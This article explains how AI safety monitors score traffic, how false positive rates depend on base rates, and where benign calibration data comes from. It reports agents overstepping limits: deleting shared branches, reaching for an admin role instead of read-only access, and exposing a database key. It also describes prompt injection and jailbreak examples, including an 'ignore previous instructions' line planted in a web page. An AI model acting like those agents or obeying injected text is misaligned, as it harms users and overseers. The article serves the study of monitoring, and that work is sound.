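# How AI safety monitors define, sample and track benign traffic

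## How a monitor works and where benign traffic enters

An AI safety monitor scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and flags those that look harmful. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but refusal is unreliable (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*), so operators add monitors as a further barrier.

Most traffic through a monitor is benign, meaning that the operator's policy permits it, whether or not it is common. A request for a birthday poem is benign, and so is a toxicologist's question about lethal doses on a service that allows such questions. "Typical" has the narrower meaning of statistically common in past traffic. A monitor that treats unusual requests as harmful will flag the toxicologist's question even though the policy permits it.

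### From a request to a flag

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to execute a SQL injection attack, which inserts database commands through a website's input fields. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example of what its monitor for Google's Gemini models should catch. The monitor converts the message, called the item, into a number, called the score, and flags the item if the score is above a threshold.

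How to respond to a flag is a separate decision, and operators make it differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A monitor that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspect ones to a monitor that uses more (a cascade), and the user gets a refusal only if the final score is too high. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different response in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A flagged command does not run, and the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a human takes over. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a longer path for the company's internal traffic: small probes, a model-based reviewer,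 an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response.

Monitors also differ in what they score. Kramár and colleagues score prompts. Cunningham and colleagues rescore an exchange continuously while the model writes its answer, so one brief spike in the score can cut off a harmless reply. Claude Code's monitor evaluates single commands. A false positive rate per command is a different quantity from a rate per conversation, even when both are reported only as percentages.

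### What monitors look for

The SQL question is misuse because the user wants something the policy forbids. A similar but benign example is a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Kramár and colleagues count this request as permitted, although it shares much of its vocabulary with a request for an attack.

In prompt injection, the user is innocent and the harmful text comes from another source. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page that contains a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and run a downloaded script. Claude Code has a monitor that scans files, web pages and other tool results for such lines and attaches a warning before the agent receives them. Benign documents also contain many instructions, and installation guides consist almost entirely of them.

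The remaining use concerns agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that act outside their task. In one example, which Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. No attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another agent that was supposed to set up read-only billing access but tried to use a role with full administrative control.

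Agents make "benign" harder to define, because whether an action such as a deletion is benign can depend on whether the user asked for it. The monitor therefore has to assess both the command and the authorization for it. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and in most of the misses the company examined, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

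### How a monitor computes its score

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the monitored model, often by taking little more than a weighted sum of them. The model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations per token.

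A fine-tuned classifier is a separate language model that developers train further on examples labeled harmful or benign. Anthropic built its second-stage weapons classifier this way, by training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, on synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules.

A prompted classifier needs no extra training. The operator puts the item into a fixed set of instructions, sends it to a general-purpose model and reads its verdict. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested returns a plain yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the operator has to change how readily it flags items by rewording the instructions. In Claude Code's monitor, for example, the first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and flags 8.5% of benign commands. The second stage re-examines the flagged commands with the same prompt except for a final instruction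 to reason carefully, after which 0.4% of benign commands remain flagged.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Kucukkurt and Elasky, in *releasing benign trajectories for monitoringbench*, ran several monitors on complete runs of a coding agent, 550 with a hidden attack and 550 without. For the monitor built on the model Kimi K3 they report these counts, which cover 547 of the benign runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
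|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 472 (true positives) | 78 (false negatives) | 550 |
| Benign runs | 13 (false positives) | 534 (true negatives) | 547 |
| All runs | 485 | 612 | 1,097 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags (472 of 550, or 86%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags (13 of 547, or 2.4%). Some papers use other terms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of model misbehavior, uses "miss rate" for one minus the TPR and "false alarm rate" for the FPR.

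Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 472 of 485, or 97%. That looks excellent, but it depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, which in this test is one half by design. With b for the base rate,

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

If the same monitor runs on 100,000 runs, of which 100 are attacks, it flags about 86 attacks and about 2,370 benign runs, and precision falls to 3.5%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion alarms long before anyone monitored language models. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, includes an intermediate case in which a TPR of 95.4%, an FPR of 5.6% and a base rate of 8.1% give a precision of about 0.60. The paper calls that base rate realistic, but it is the share of rogue runs in the benchmark's own test set, and deployed agents may well go wrong much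 less often.

TPR and FPR both change with the threshold, so researchers often summarize a monitor with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A high AUROC can hide very poor detection at a particular threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called MTK on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For one family, which attaches an adversarial suffix to the request, the AUROC on the model Llama-3 was 0.918, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the detector caught only 0.2% of those attacks.

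Both figures can be true because the attacks scored above most benign prompts but below the top few percent, where the threshold has to be. On the older model Llama-2, the same attacks scored very close to the threshold, and detection rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Whether the monitor worked therefore depended on the scores of a small number of benign prompts.

### Three roles for benign data

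Tehabsim and colleagues write the score of an item x as s(x; R), where R is the reference data that a detector learns from or compares new items with. For a probe or a fine-tuned classifier, R is the training examples. For MTK, it is a stored bank of 1,600 prompts, half malicious and half benign. Most of the benign half comes from Dolly and Alpaca, two curated collections of instructions for chat models. At each layer of the monitored model, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their closeness to the new one and counts how many malicious examples come before the nearest benign ones. Changing the benign examples can therefore change a prompt's score even when the prompt stays the same.

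When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank of reference examples and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of the suffix attacks on the model Mistral ranged from none to all. But the variation between banks did not consistently exceed ordinary sampling noise, and their controlled experiments replaced only malicious examples. The result shows that reference data matter, but not how much of the effect comes from the benign examples.

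The second role is calibration. The operator picks a target false positive rate, say 1%, runs the monitor on a benign calibration set, and places the threshold at the score that only 1% of the set exceeds. This step uses no attack data. Karne, for example, set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations.

The budget holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, but it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the monitored model. Part of the reason is that MTK's reference bank contained Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' text and pulled the threshold down. The rate on real traffic can also fall below the target. Cunningham and colleagues set two versions of Anthropic's safeguard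 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the two versions refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

The error rate that a paper or company reports comes from a benign test set, separate from the other two. The choice of set can affect that rate more than the choice of monitor. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a prompted classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts, 14% of short cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and 20% of longer benign conversations about security. One of their probes flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones, made by surrounding ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) states that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary benign text may look strong while it blocks realistic benign prompts.

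Real traffic is the obvious remedy, but nobody has labeled it. The first version of Anthropic's safeguard, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot, or about 19 conversations. For the latest version, Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% from a month of shadow deployment, in which the monitor ran on live traffic but its decisions had no effect. The flag rate is the share of all traffic, harmful and benign, that the monitor flagged. The FPR could be much lower than the flag rate, but it cannot be higher as long as the monitor flags harmful items more readily than benign ones.

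### The claim of neglect

One complaint about this field is that researchers take less care with benign data than with attacks. They are said to gather attacks from many places, sort them into families and keep refining them, but to use whatever harmless text is at hand for the benign side. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the benign samples in several common datasets are often short greetings or factual questions, too easy to test anything. Network security has an older parallel. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) describes widely used intrusion datasets with several classes of attack and a single class called "normal", and its informal review found that all but one of the works it covered accepted those labels without question.

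The quantity of data is a poor test of the claim, partly because harmless text is easy to collect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14, so its benign set is larger but draws on fewer sources. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real commands but only 52 real overeager actions, because such actions are hard to find.

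The presence or absence of benign data is more informative. *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) recorded whether each dataset contained normal user behavior, and a similar tally of monitor benchmarks would test the claim directly. MonitoringBench, a set of 2,644 attacks by coding agents, would support it, since Kucukkurt and Elasky released their benign runs later, as a supplement. Unequal checking of labels would also support it. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, the ordinary benign examples are machine paraphrases of public collections, and their labels were not independently audited as deeply as those of the harder benign set. When Kucukkurt and Elasky checked their 550 benign runs, they had to replace 12, nine of them because the agent, with no instruction to attack anything, had read a sensitive database key and used or exposed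 it.

The claim would be weakened if developers let benign traffic shape the design, or reported false positives on traffic other than the calibration set. For example, when Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they give errors on ordinary benign prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. A gap in the public literature is weaker evidence of neglect than a published threshold that fails on real users, because a company may have a careful sample of its users' traffic and publish nothing about it for privacy or security reasons.

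## Working out how many false alarms a deployment can bear

Whether an FPR of 1% or 0.1% is low enough depends on how rare harmful items are in the traffic. For most products, nobody outside the operator knows that rate, and the operator may not know it well either. Calculating the required FPR from that rate takes a few lines, and the result is often far below what a benchmark with a few hundred benign items can measure.

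### From base rate to precision

The earlier formula for precision follows from Bayes' theorem. Write H for the event that an item is harmful and F for the event that the monitor flags it. Precision is then

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / P(F).

Here P(H) is the base rate b, P(F | H) is the TPR, and P(F) is the flag rate. Correct flags make up TPR × b of all traffic, and false flags make up FPR × (1 − b). Substituting their sum for P(F) gives the formula.

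Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

correct flags / false flags = (TPR / FPR) × (b / (1 − b)).

The first factor is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a harmful item as a benign one. The second depends only on the traffic. If 1 item in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor must be about 100,000 times as likely to flag a harmful item as a benign one for half of its flags to be correct.

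Few monitors come near that. In *PIDS-Bench*, an injection detector fine-tuned from the small language model DeBERTa has a precision of 0.893 when 10% of items are injections, 0.431 at 1% and 0.070 at 0.1%. All three figures correspond to a TPR about 75 times the FPR. If 1 in 100,000 items were an injection, the same ratio would mean that about 1 flag in 1,300 was correct.

This extrapolation assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes. That is reasonable if the operator just sees fewer attacks of the same kind, but not if the benign traffic also differs from the benign test set.

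### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

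The argument starts from an imagined small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The installation produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate of intrusive records is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. Lowering the TPR to a more realistic 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion, and in Axelsson's view nobody would then care when the alarm went off. The FPR therefore matters far more than the TPR, and the installation needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000.

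The required false positive rate (FPR) depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson assumed a limit of about half of all alarms, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this experimentally in intrusion detection. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose trust in the device well before that point. A stricter limit would require an even lower FPR.

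Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some of the other detectors came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted they would do as well in the field. In one large evaluation for the US defense research agency DARPA, detection fell sharply on attacks the detectors had not seen, while false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the organizers had varied the attacks between training and test data but not the background traffic. If so, the test could not have measured how the detectors behaved on unfamiliar benign activity.

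The base rates are the weakest part of the argument. Axelsson called them subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. But the conclusion holds even if they contain fairly large errors. If there were twenty intrusions a day instead of two, the required FPR would rise tenfold to 1 in 10,000, which is still demanding.

### Ten million exchanges a day

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 90% catches 90 of them. The table gives the number of false flags at several FPRs. Two of these, 0.38% and 0.05%, are the refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues give for the first and latest versions of Anthropic's safeguard. Using them as FPRs assumes that every refusal was a mistake.

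| FPR | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500,000 | 90 | 0.018% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 90 | 0.24% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

The last row comes from setting correct and false flags equal:

FPR = TPR × b / (1 − b) = 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.000009,

or 9 in a million. For any other target precision p, multiply that figure by (1 − p) / p. An operator content with one correct flag in ten could accept 81 false flags per million benign exchanges, and one who wants nine in ten correct could accept only 1 per million.

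An ordinary test set is too small to confirm rates this low. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports one detector that flagged none of 825 benign runs. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detector's FPR is at most 0.4%, and this upper bound is more than 400 times the rate in the last row.

Raising the TPR barely improves precision. If the monitor with an FPR of 0.05% caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90, its precision would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to 3.5%. Abbasi and colleagues found the same pattern in a real monitor, AlignmentCheck, a published prompt used to have a language model check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B caught 90.0% of hijacked agents and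 flagged 17.3% of benign runs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% of hijacked agents but flagged only 3.8% of benign runs. If 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

AUROC, the usual summary measure, does not show this difference. AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a logistic regression detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879 on a different benchmark, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%.

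### Exchanges and users

These rates are per exchange, but a regular user has many exchanges. Suppose a benign user has 200, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag. The chance that none is flagged is 0.9995 to the power 200, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of such users get at least one false flag. At an FPR of 0.38%, the share is about 53%.

Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem". The calculation above grouped the audit records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day. The same rate per record would mean ten a day. Axelsson thought a fuller study would use different units for different detectors and types of intrusion.

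The 9.5% figure holds only if errors fall on users at random, and they don't, because people return to the same subjects. A toxicologist falsely flagged for a question about lethal doses will probably ask similar questions next week, and the monitor will probably make the same mistake. A monitor that reads each reply with the earlier conversation can also repeat an error within one conversation, because the passage that raised its score is still there on the next turn.

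False alarms concentrate on certain kinds of benign use. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, the benign runs that resemble attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues set an activation probe and separate classifier models to each refuse 0.1% of the same public chat data, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Monitors with the same overall refusal rate can therefore burden different users.

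A second hypothetical example shows why this matters to an operator. A monitor with an FPR of 0.05% checks 10 million exchanges, 200 from each of 50,000 users, and raises about 5,000 false flags. If errors are independent, the flags are spread over roughly 4,760 users, nearly all of whom get just one. If the errors instead all fall on 500 users who work in a sensitive field, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of their exchanges, the overall FPR and the number of false flags stay the same, but each of those users gets about ten.

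Suppose the operator tries to reduce false alarms by acting only on accounts with at least three flags. About 8 benign users reach three flags if errors are independent, but nearly all of the 500 do if errors concentrate on them. If there are also ten real attackers, all of whom reach three flags, then attackers make up 56% of the flagged accounts when errors are independent and 2% when they are concentrated. An operator who computes the rule's precision from the per-exchange FPR alone will get 56%, even where the true figure is closer to 2%.

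The mix of benign traffic affects precision even when runs aren't grouped by user. At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression's precision is 11.7% when all the benign runs are ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them are hard negatives, and 3.9% when all of them are. The same monitor would therefore be less precise on a coding assistant for security engineers than on a general chatbot with the same attack rate.

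### How rare misuse is in real traffic

Benchmarks are a poor guide to the base rate of attacks, because their designers choose how many attacks to include. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also contained benign examples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues' own calculations mostly use base rates of 1% to 10%, and the number of test runs they had limited how low they could go.

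*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehavior, assumes a misbehavior rate of 8%. That figure is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. The *StepShield* monitor that had a precision of about 60% when 8.1% of runs went wrong would have a precision of about 15% if 1% went wrong and under 2% if 0.1% did.

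The largest published count of misuse in real use came from a failure at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message they had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest were red-teaming (attacks staged as a test). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though the company also mentioned a handful of conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

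That is about 9 flagged transcripts per million exchanges, or 0.5 per million without the tests. One transcript can hold many exchanges, so the rate per transcript must be higher. The users were contractors whom outside vendors had vetted, often weakly by Anthropic's account. The count covers only biological misuse, and nobody knows how much the screening missed. It suggests that such misuse was rarer on those platforms than the hypothetical service's 1 in 100,000, but it is weak evidence about fraud or hacking on a public chatbot.

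The count is also relevant to whether an FPR of 9 in a million is attainable, because a capable model with a suitable prompt evidently can flag that little traffic. But a monitor can also have a low flag rate because it misses misuse, so without the TPR the count does not show that a monitor could catch 90% of misuse at that FPR.

For misbehaving agents, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of agent runs and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from internal red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. That is between 10 and 100 moderate-severity alerts per million runs, including those from red-teaming. This is again a rate of alerts, so it leaves out any misbehavior the monitor missed.

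A production flag rate, combined with an assumed catch rate, gives an upper limit on the base rate of misuse. Anthropic's latest safeguard refused 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic, so the harmful queries it caught were at most 0.05% of the total. If it caught 90% of harmful queries, the base rate for weapons-related misuse was at most 0.056%, or about 1 in 1,800. The true rate could be far lower. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted across seven harm areas, from cyberattacks to fraud. Such case studies do not narrow the estimate because they lack the total counts of traffic and misuse needed to calculate a rate.

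An operator might hope to work out the base rate from its own flag rate by subtracting the false positives. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

b = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Estimating the base rate of misuse from the flag rate fails when misuse is rare. In the hypothetical service with an FPR of 0.05%, the flag rate is 0.0509%, and almost all flags are false positives. If the operator's estimate of the FPR is off by just 0.01 percentage points, the estimated base rate is off by about ten times its true value and may be negative. Reading the flagged items is a better way to count what the monitor caught. To find what it missed, someone would have to search the unflagged traffic, where only about 1 exchange in a million is harmful.

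### When rarity matters less

Base rates also change, sometimes within a day. Cunningham and colleagues report that human testers attacking the latest version of Anthropic's safeguard made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour. One person working at that rate would more than double the hypothetical service's daily count of harmful exchanges in an hour. If a campaign raised the base rate to 1 in 1,000, and the monitor with an FPR of 0.05% detected the new attacks as well as the old ones, it would produce 9,000 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, a precision of 64%. If it caught only 10% of the new attacks, precision would be about 17%, still much higher than on a day without a campaign. A base rate counted per user would change much less, since one attacker can send thousands of messages.

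Axelsson expected the long-run trend to go the other way, because faster computers would produce more benign records while intrusions would not increase as quickly. That is less clear with AI agents on both sides, since attackers can automate their attempts too.

How much precision an operator needs also depends on what a flag triggers. Axelsson's limit of one half concerned a person who reads the alarms. In a cascade, the first monitor's flags only send items to a second monitor, which does not start ignoring flags when most of them are false. The probe in Anthropic's latest safeguard passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe passes on do not lead to a refusal. That would be far too many false alarms for a person, but it is worthwhile in a filter because the cascade uses about 40 times less computation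 than running a single large classifier on every exchange.

The filter also changes the base rate for the second monitor. On the hypothetical service, a first stage like this would send 550,000 exchanges a day to the second. If these included 95 of the 100 harmful ones, the base rate in the second stage would be about 1 in 5,800 instead of 1 in 100,000. To get 90 correct and 90 false flags, the second monitor could wrongly flag about 0.016% of the benign exchanges it receives, 18 times the rate allowed for a single monitor. But the first monitor has already flagged these benign exchanges as suspicious, so the second is likely to make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

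Harmful items also have to pass both stages. When Anthropic monitors its own internal use, it adds second-stage filters that remove common false positives before a researcher looks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that these filters cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives. If such a filter kept 40% of the correct flags, the ratio of correct to false flags would still improve 74-fold, but the system would lose 60% of the harmful items it had already caught.

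## Defining normal use and collecting a sample of it

Every false positive rate is measured on a particular set of benign items. To measure one that applies to its own service, an operator has to decide what counts as benign and then collect a sample that resembles its traffic.

### Permitted use and typical use

An operator can define benign use by a written policy or by what past traffic looks like. Most requests are benign under either definition, since they are both permitted and common.

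The definitions differ on rare requests that the policy allows, such as the toxicologist's question about lethal doses, and on common requests that the policy forbids. Suppose a tutoring service does not let its model write whole essays. Students will ask for essays anyway, probably often, and a monitor that learned normal use from the service's logs would classify those requests as normal. If an attacker sends ten thousand copies of one jailbreak and they end up in the data for the monitor's next version, that version would classify the jailbreak as normal too.

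Both definitions are useful, because the policy determines each item's label and past traffic determines the proportions in the sample. The proportions matter because the FPR that users experience is an average over what they actually send. Problems arise when items are labeled by how common they are. Tehabsim and colleagues found something similar in MTK, the detector that compares a prompt with stored examples. Its final stage learns what benign prompts look like and scores how far a prompt departs from them. On three of four models, fewer malicious examples ranked ahead of the nearest benign ones for jailbreaks with an adversarial suffix than for ordinary benign prompts. MTK's score therefore reflects how unusual a prompt is, which is only loosely related to whether a policy forbids it.

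When the operator changes the policy, some of the old policy labels become wrong and someone has to redo them.

### Writing down what a monitor should let through

Anthropic's first safeguard against weapons misuse is a detailed published example of turning a policy into data. For the chemical weapons version, *Constitutional Classifiers* prints two lists of rules in plain language, which the company calls constitutions. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on buying them. The much longer permitted list includes the chemistry of cooking, the properties of household cleaners, high-school lab procedures and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons.

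Some permitted entries echo the wording of the restricted ones, apparently on purpose. Examples include purification of natural gas, release systems for a computer program, and increasing one's concentration at work. A classifier that reacted to words like "purification" or "release" would misclassify them.

The permitted list also contains requests for fake IDs, ransomware and phishing scams. The paper describes these as harmful, but they are unrelated to chemical weapons, so this classifier should not flag them. "Benign" in one monitor's training data can therefore mean only that a request is outside that monitor's scope. A team that reused this data for a fraud monitor without checking it would train the monitor to treat requests for fake IDs as benign.

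To turn the lists into examples, Anthropic used a model trained to be helpful without refusing anything. It wrote queries for the categories on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team then multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. The benign examples went through this step too. Otherwise, the classifier would have seen odd formats only in harmful requests and could have learned to treat an odd format as a sign of harm. Finally, the team added harmless queries collected from outside contractors, not users.

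The early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. An improved method, applied to the same constitution, reduced this to about 1.74%. The team used a substantially larger permitted list, but also reset the thresholds and widened the data augmentation, so the drop cannot be attributed to the list alone. Still, the paper calls specifying permitted categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

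Written categories still cover only the uses somebody thought of. Cunningham and colleagues trained the later versions on the same kind of synthetic data, but they suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

### How Google divided its benign data

Kramár and colleagues train their probes for cyber misuse mostly on existing prompts, which they sort by the way each prompt is likely to cause a false positive.

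| Benign data | Where it comes from | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated short prompts | Random chat and coding traffic, post-training data for Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Security questions that domain experts chose and labeled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic security conversations that never turn malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
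| Long random traffic | Coding requests padded with whole code repositories | No | No | Yes |

The training, validation and test sets share no prompts. The random traffic for training comes from one Google product, and the random traffic for validation and testing comes from another. The unrelated prompts exclude coding in the validation set and are all about coding in the test set. A probe that had only memorized the habits of one product's users would therefore do badly on the test set.

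Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by minimizing a weighted error on the validation data. Their formula gives a false positive on a hard negative one twenty-fifth of the weight of a false positive on an unrelated prompt. But the validation data contain no hard negatives, as the gaps in the validation column show, so that weight never affects the threshold. Only short unrelated prompts and short attacks determine it.

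The researchers left long prompts out of training because including them made it 22 times as expensive, mainly because the model's internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory. The long test prompts are also less natural than "random traffic" suggests. To pad each coding request, the researchers had Gemini list related public repositories from memory, then filled the prompt almost to its maximum length with their code. These prompts are a hard test of how probes handle length, and the probes' results varied enormously, but they are not a sample of the very long prompts that users send.

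### Where a sample can come from

Most teams have no product traffic to draw on, so their easiest option is a curated instruction set. Dolly contains about 15,000 prompts that employees of the software company Databricks wrote in 2023. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model the same year. Both sets were made to train helpful assistants and should contain very little harmful material, so teams can label the prompts benign without reviewing them. But the prompts don't come from people using a chatbot to get something done, and they are short. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an average input of about 19,300 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai.

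Tehabsim and colleagues found that other detectors besides MTK also produce too many false positives after calibration on Dolly. They tried five detectors on four models, and 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded their false-positive budget on real users' prompts from WildChat. The small size of the Dolly sample was not the reason, because MTK stayed closer to the budget when they calibrated it on equally small samples of real prompts from ToxicChat.

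Academic benchmarks resemble a product's traffic even less. They consist of exam questions, puzzles and coding problems, some of them older than chatbots. Again, nobody has to label the prompts by hand, because a school math problem is harmless whoever sends it. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used several of these benchmarks in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* to test HERALD, a detector that tracks how strongly a prompt's internal representation points toward "harmful" from one layer of the model to the next. HERALD flagged none of the math problems in GSM8K. On Alpaca, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts, depending on the model.

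Public chat logs record conversations with real users. WildChat holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT models and visitors to a free website who agreed to share their logs. ToxicChat comes from a 2023 online demo of Vicuna, an open model. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same demo and a related site where people compare models. People who seek out a free demo are not a representative sample of today's users. Some come to test the model's limits, and hardly any come from companies that have built the model into their products. The logs also predate most work with agents.

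All three datasets still contain harmful requests, which have to be separated out. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that WildChat's benign labels are automatic. ToxicChat has human labels, but they mark toxicity, which may not match what a monitor's policy forbids. Tehabsim and colleagues removed the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers to check whether obvious attacks had distorted their results, and the results changed little. That check misses politely worded requests for something forbidden.

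Even a small harmful remainder matters at low error rates. If a share c of a supposedly benign sample is in fact harmful, the monitor will flag

measured rate = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR.

If 0.5% of the sample is harmful, a monitor with a true FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 90% will have a measured FPR of 0.5%. That is ten times the true rate, and about 90% of the apparent false positives are correct flags. If only 0.01% of the sample is harmful, the measured FPR is 0.059%, which most operators could accept.

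Synthetic prompts avoid the problem of age because a team can generate new ones at any time, but their benign label depends on the instruction given to the model that writes them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defense against jailbreaks, used the instruction "Please generate 10 legal and unharmful prompts", which produced requests such as an email asking a professor for a homework extension. To get role-play prompts as well, the researchers added an example in which an admissions officer, under threat of severe consequences, asks how to identify applicants' race. Many policies would not clearly permit that request, so a model that imitates the example can produce prompts that are wrongly labeled benign.

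An operator's own traffic has the right users, products and dates, but its labels are its main weakness. If serious misuse is as rare as the earlier estimates suggest, an operator can treat a random sample as benign with little error, though this is less safe for common offenses like spam. The sample may also cover only part of the operator's traffic. Anthropic tested its first safeguard on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of its chatbot, so the test included no traffic from businesses that build on its models.

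### What privacy rules leave to sample

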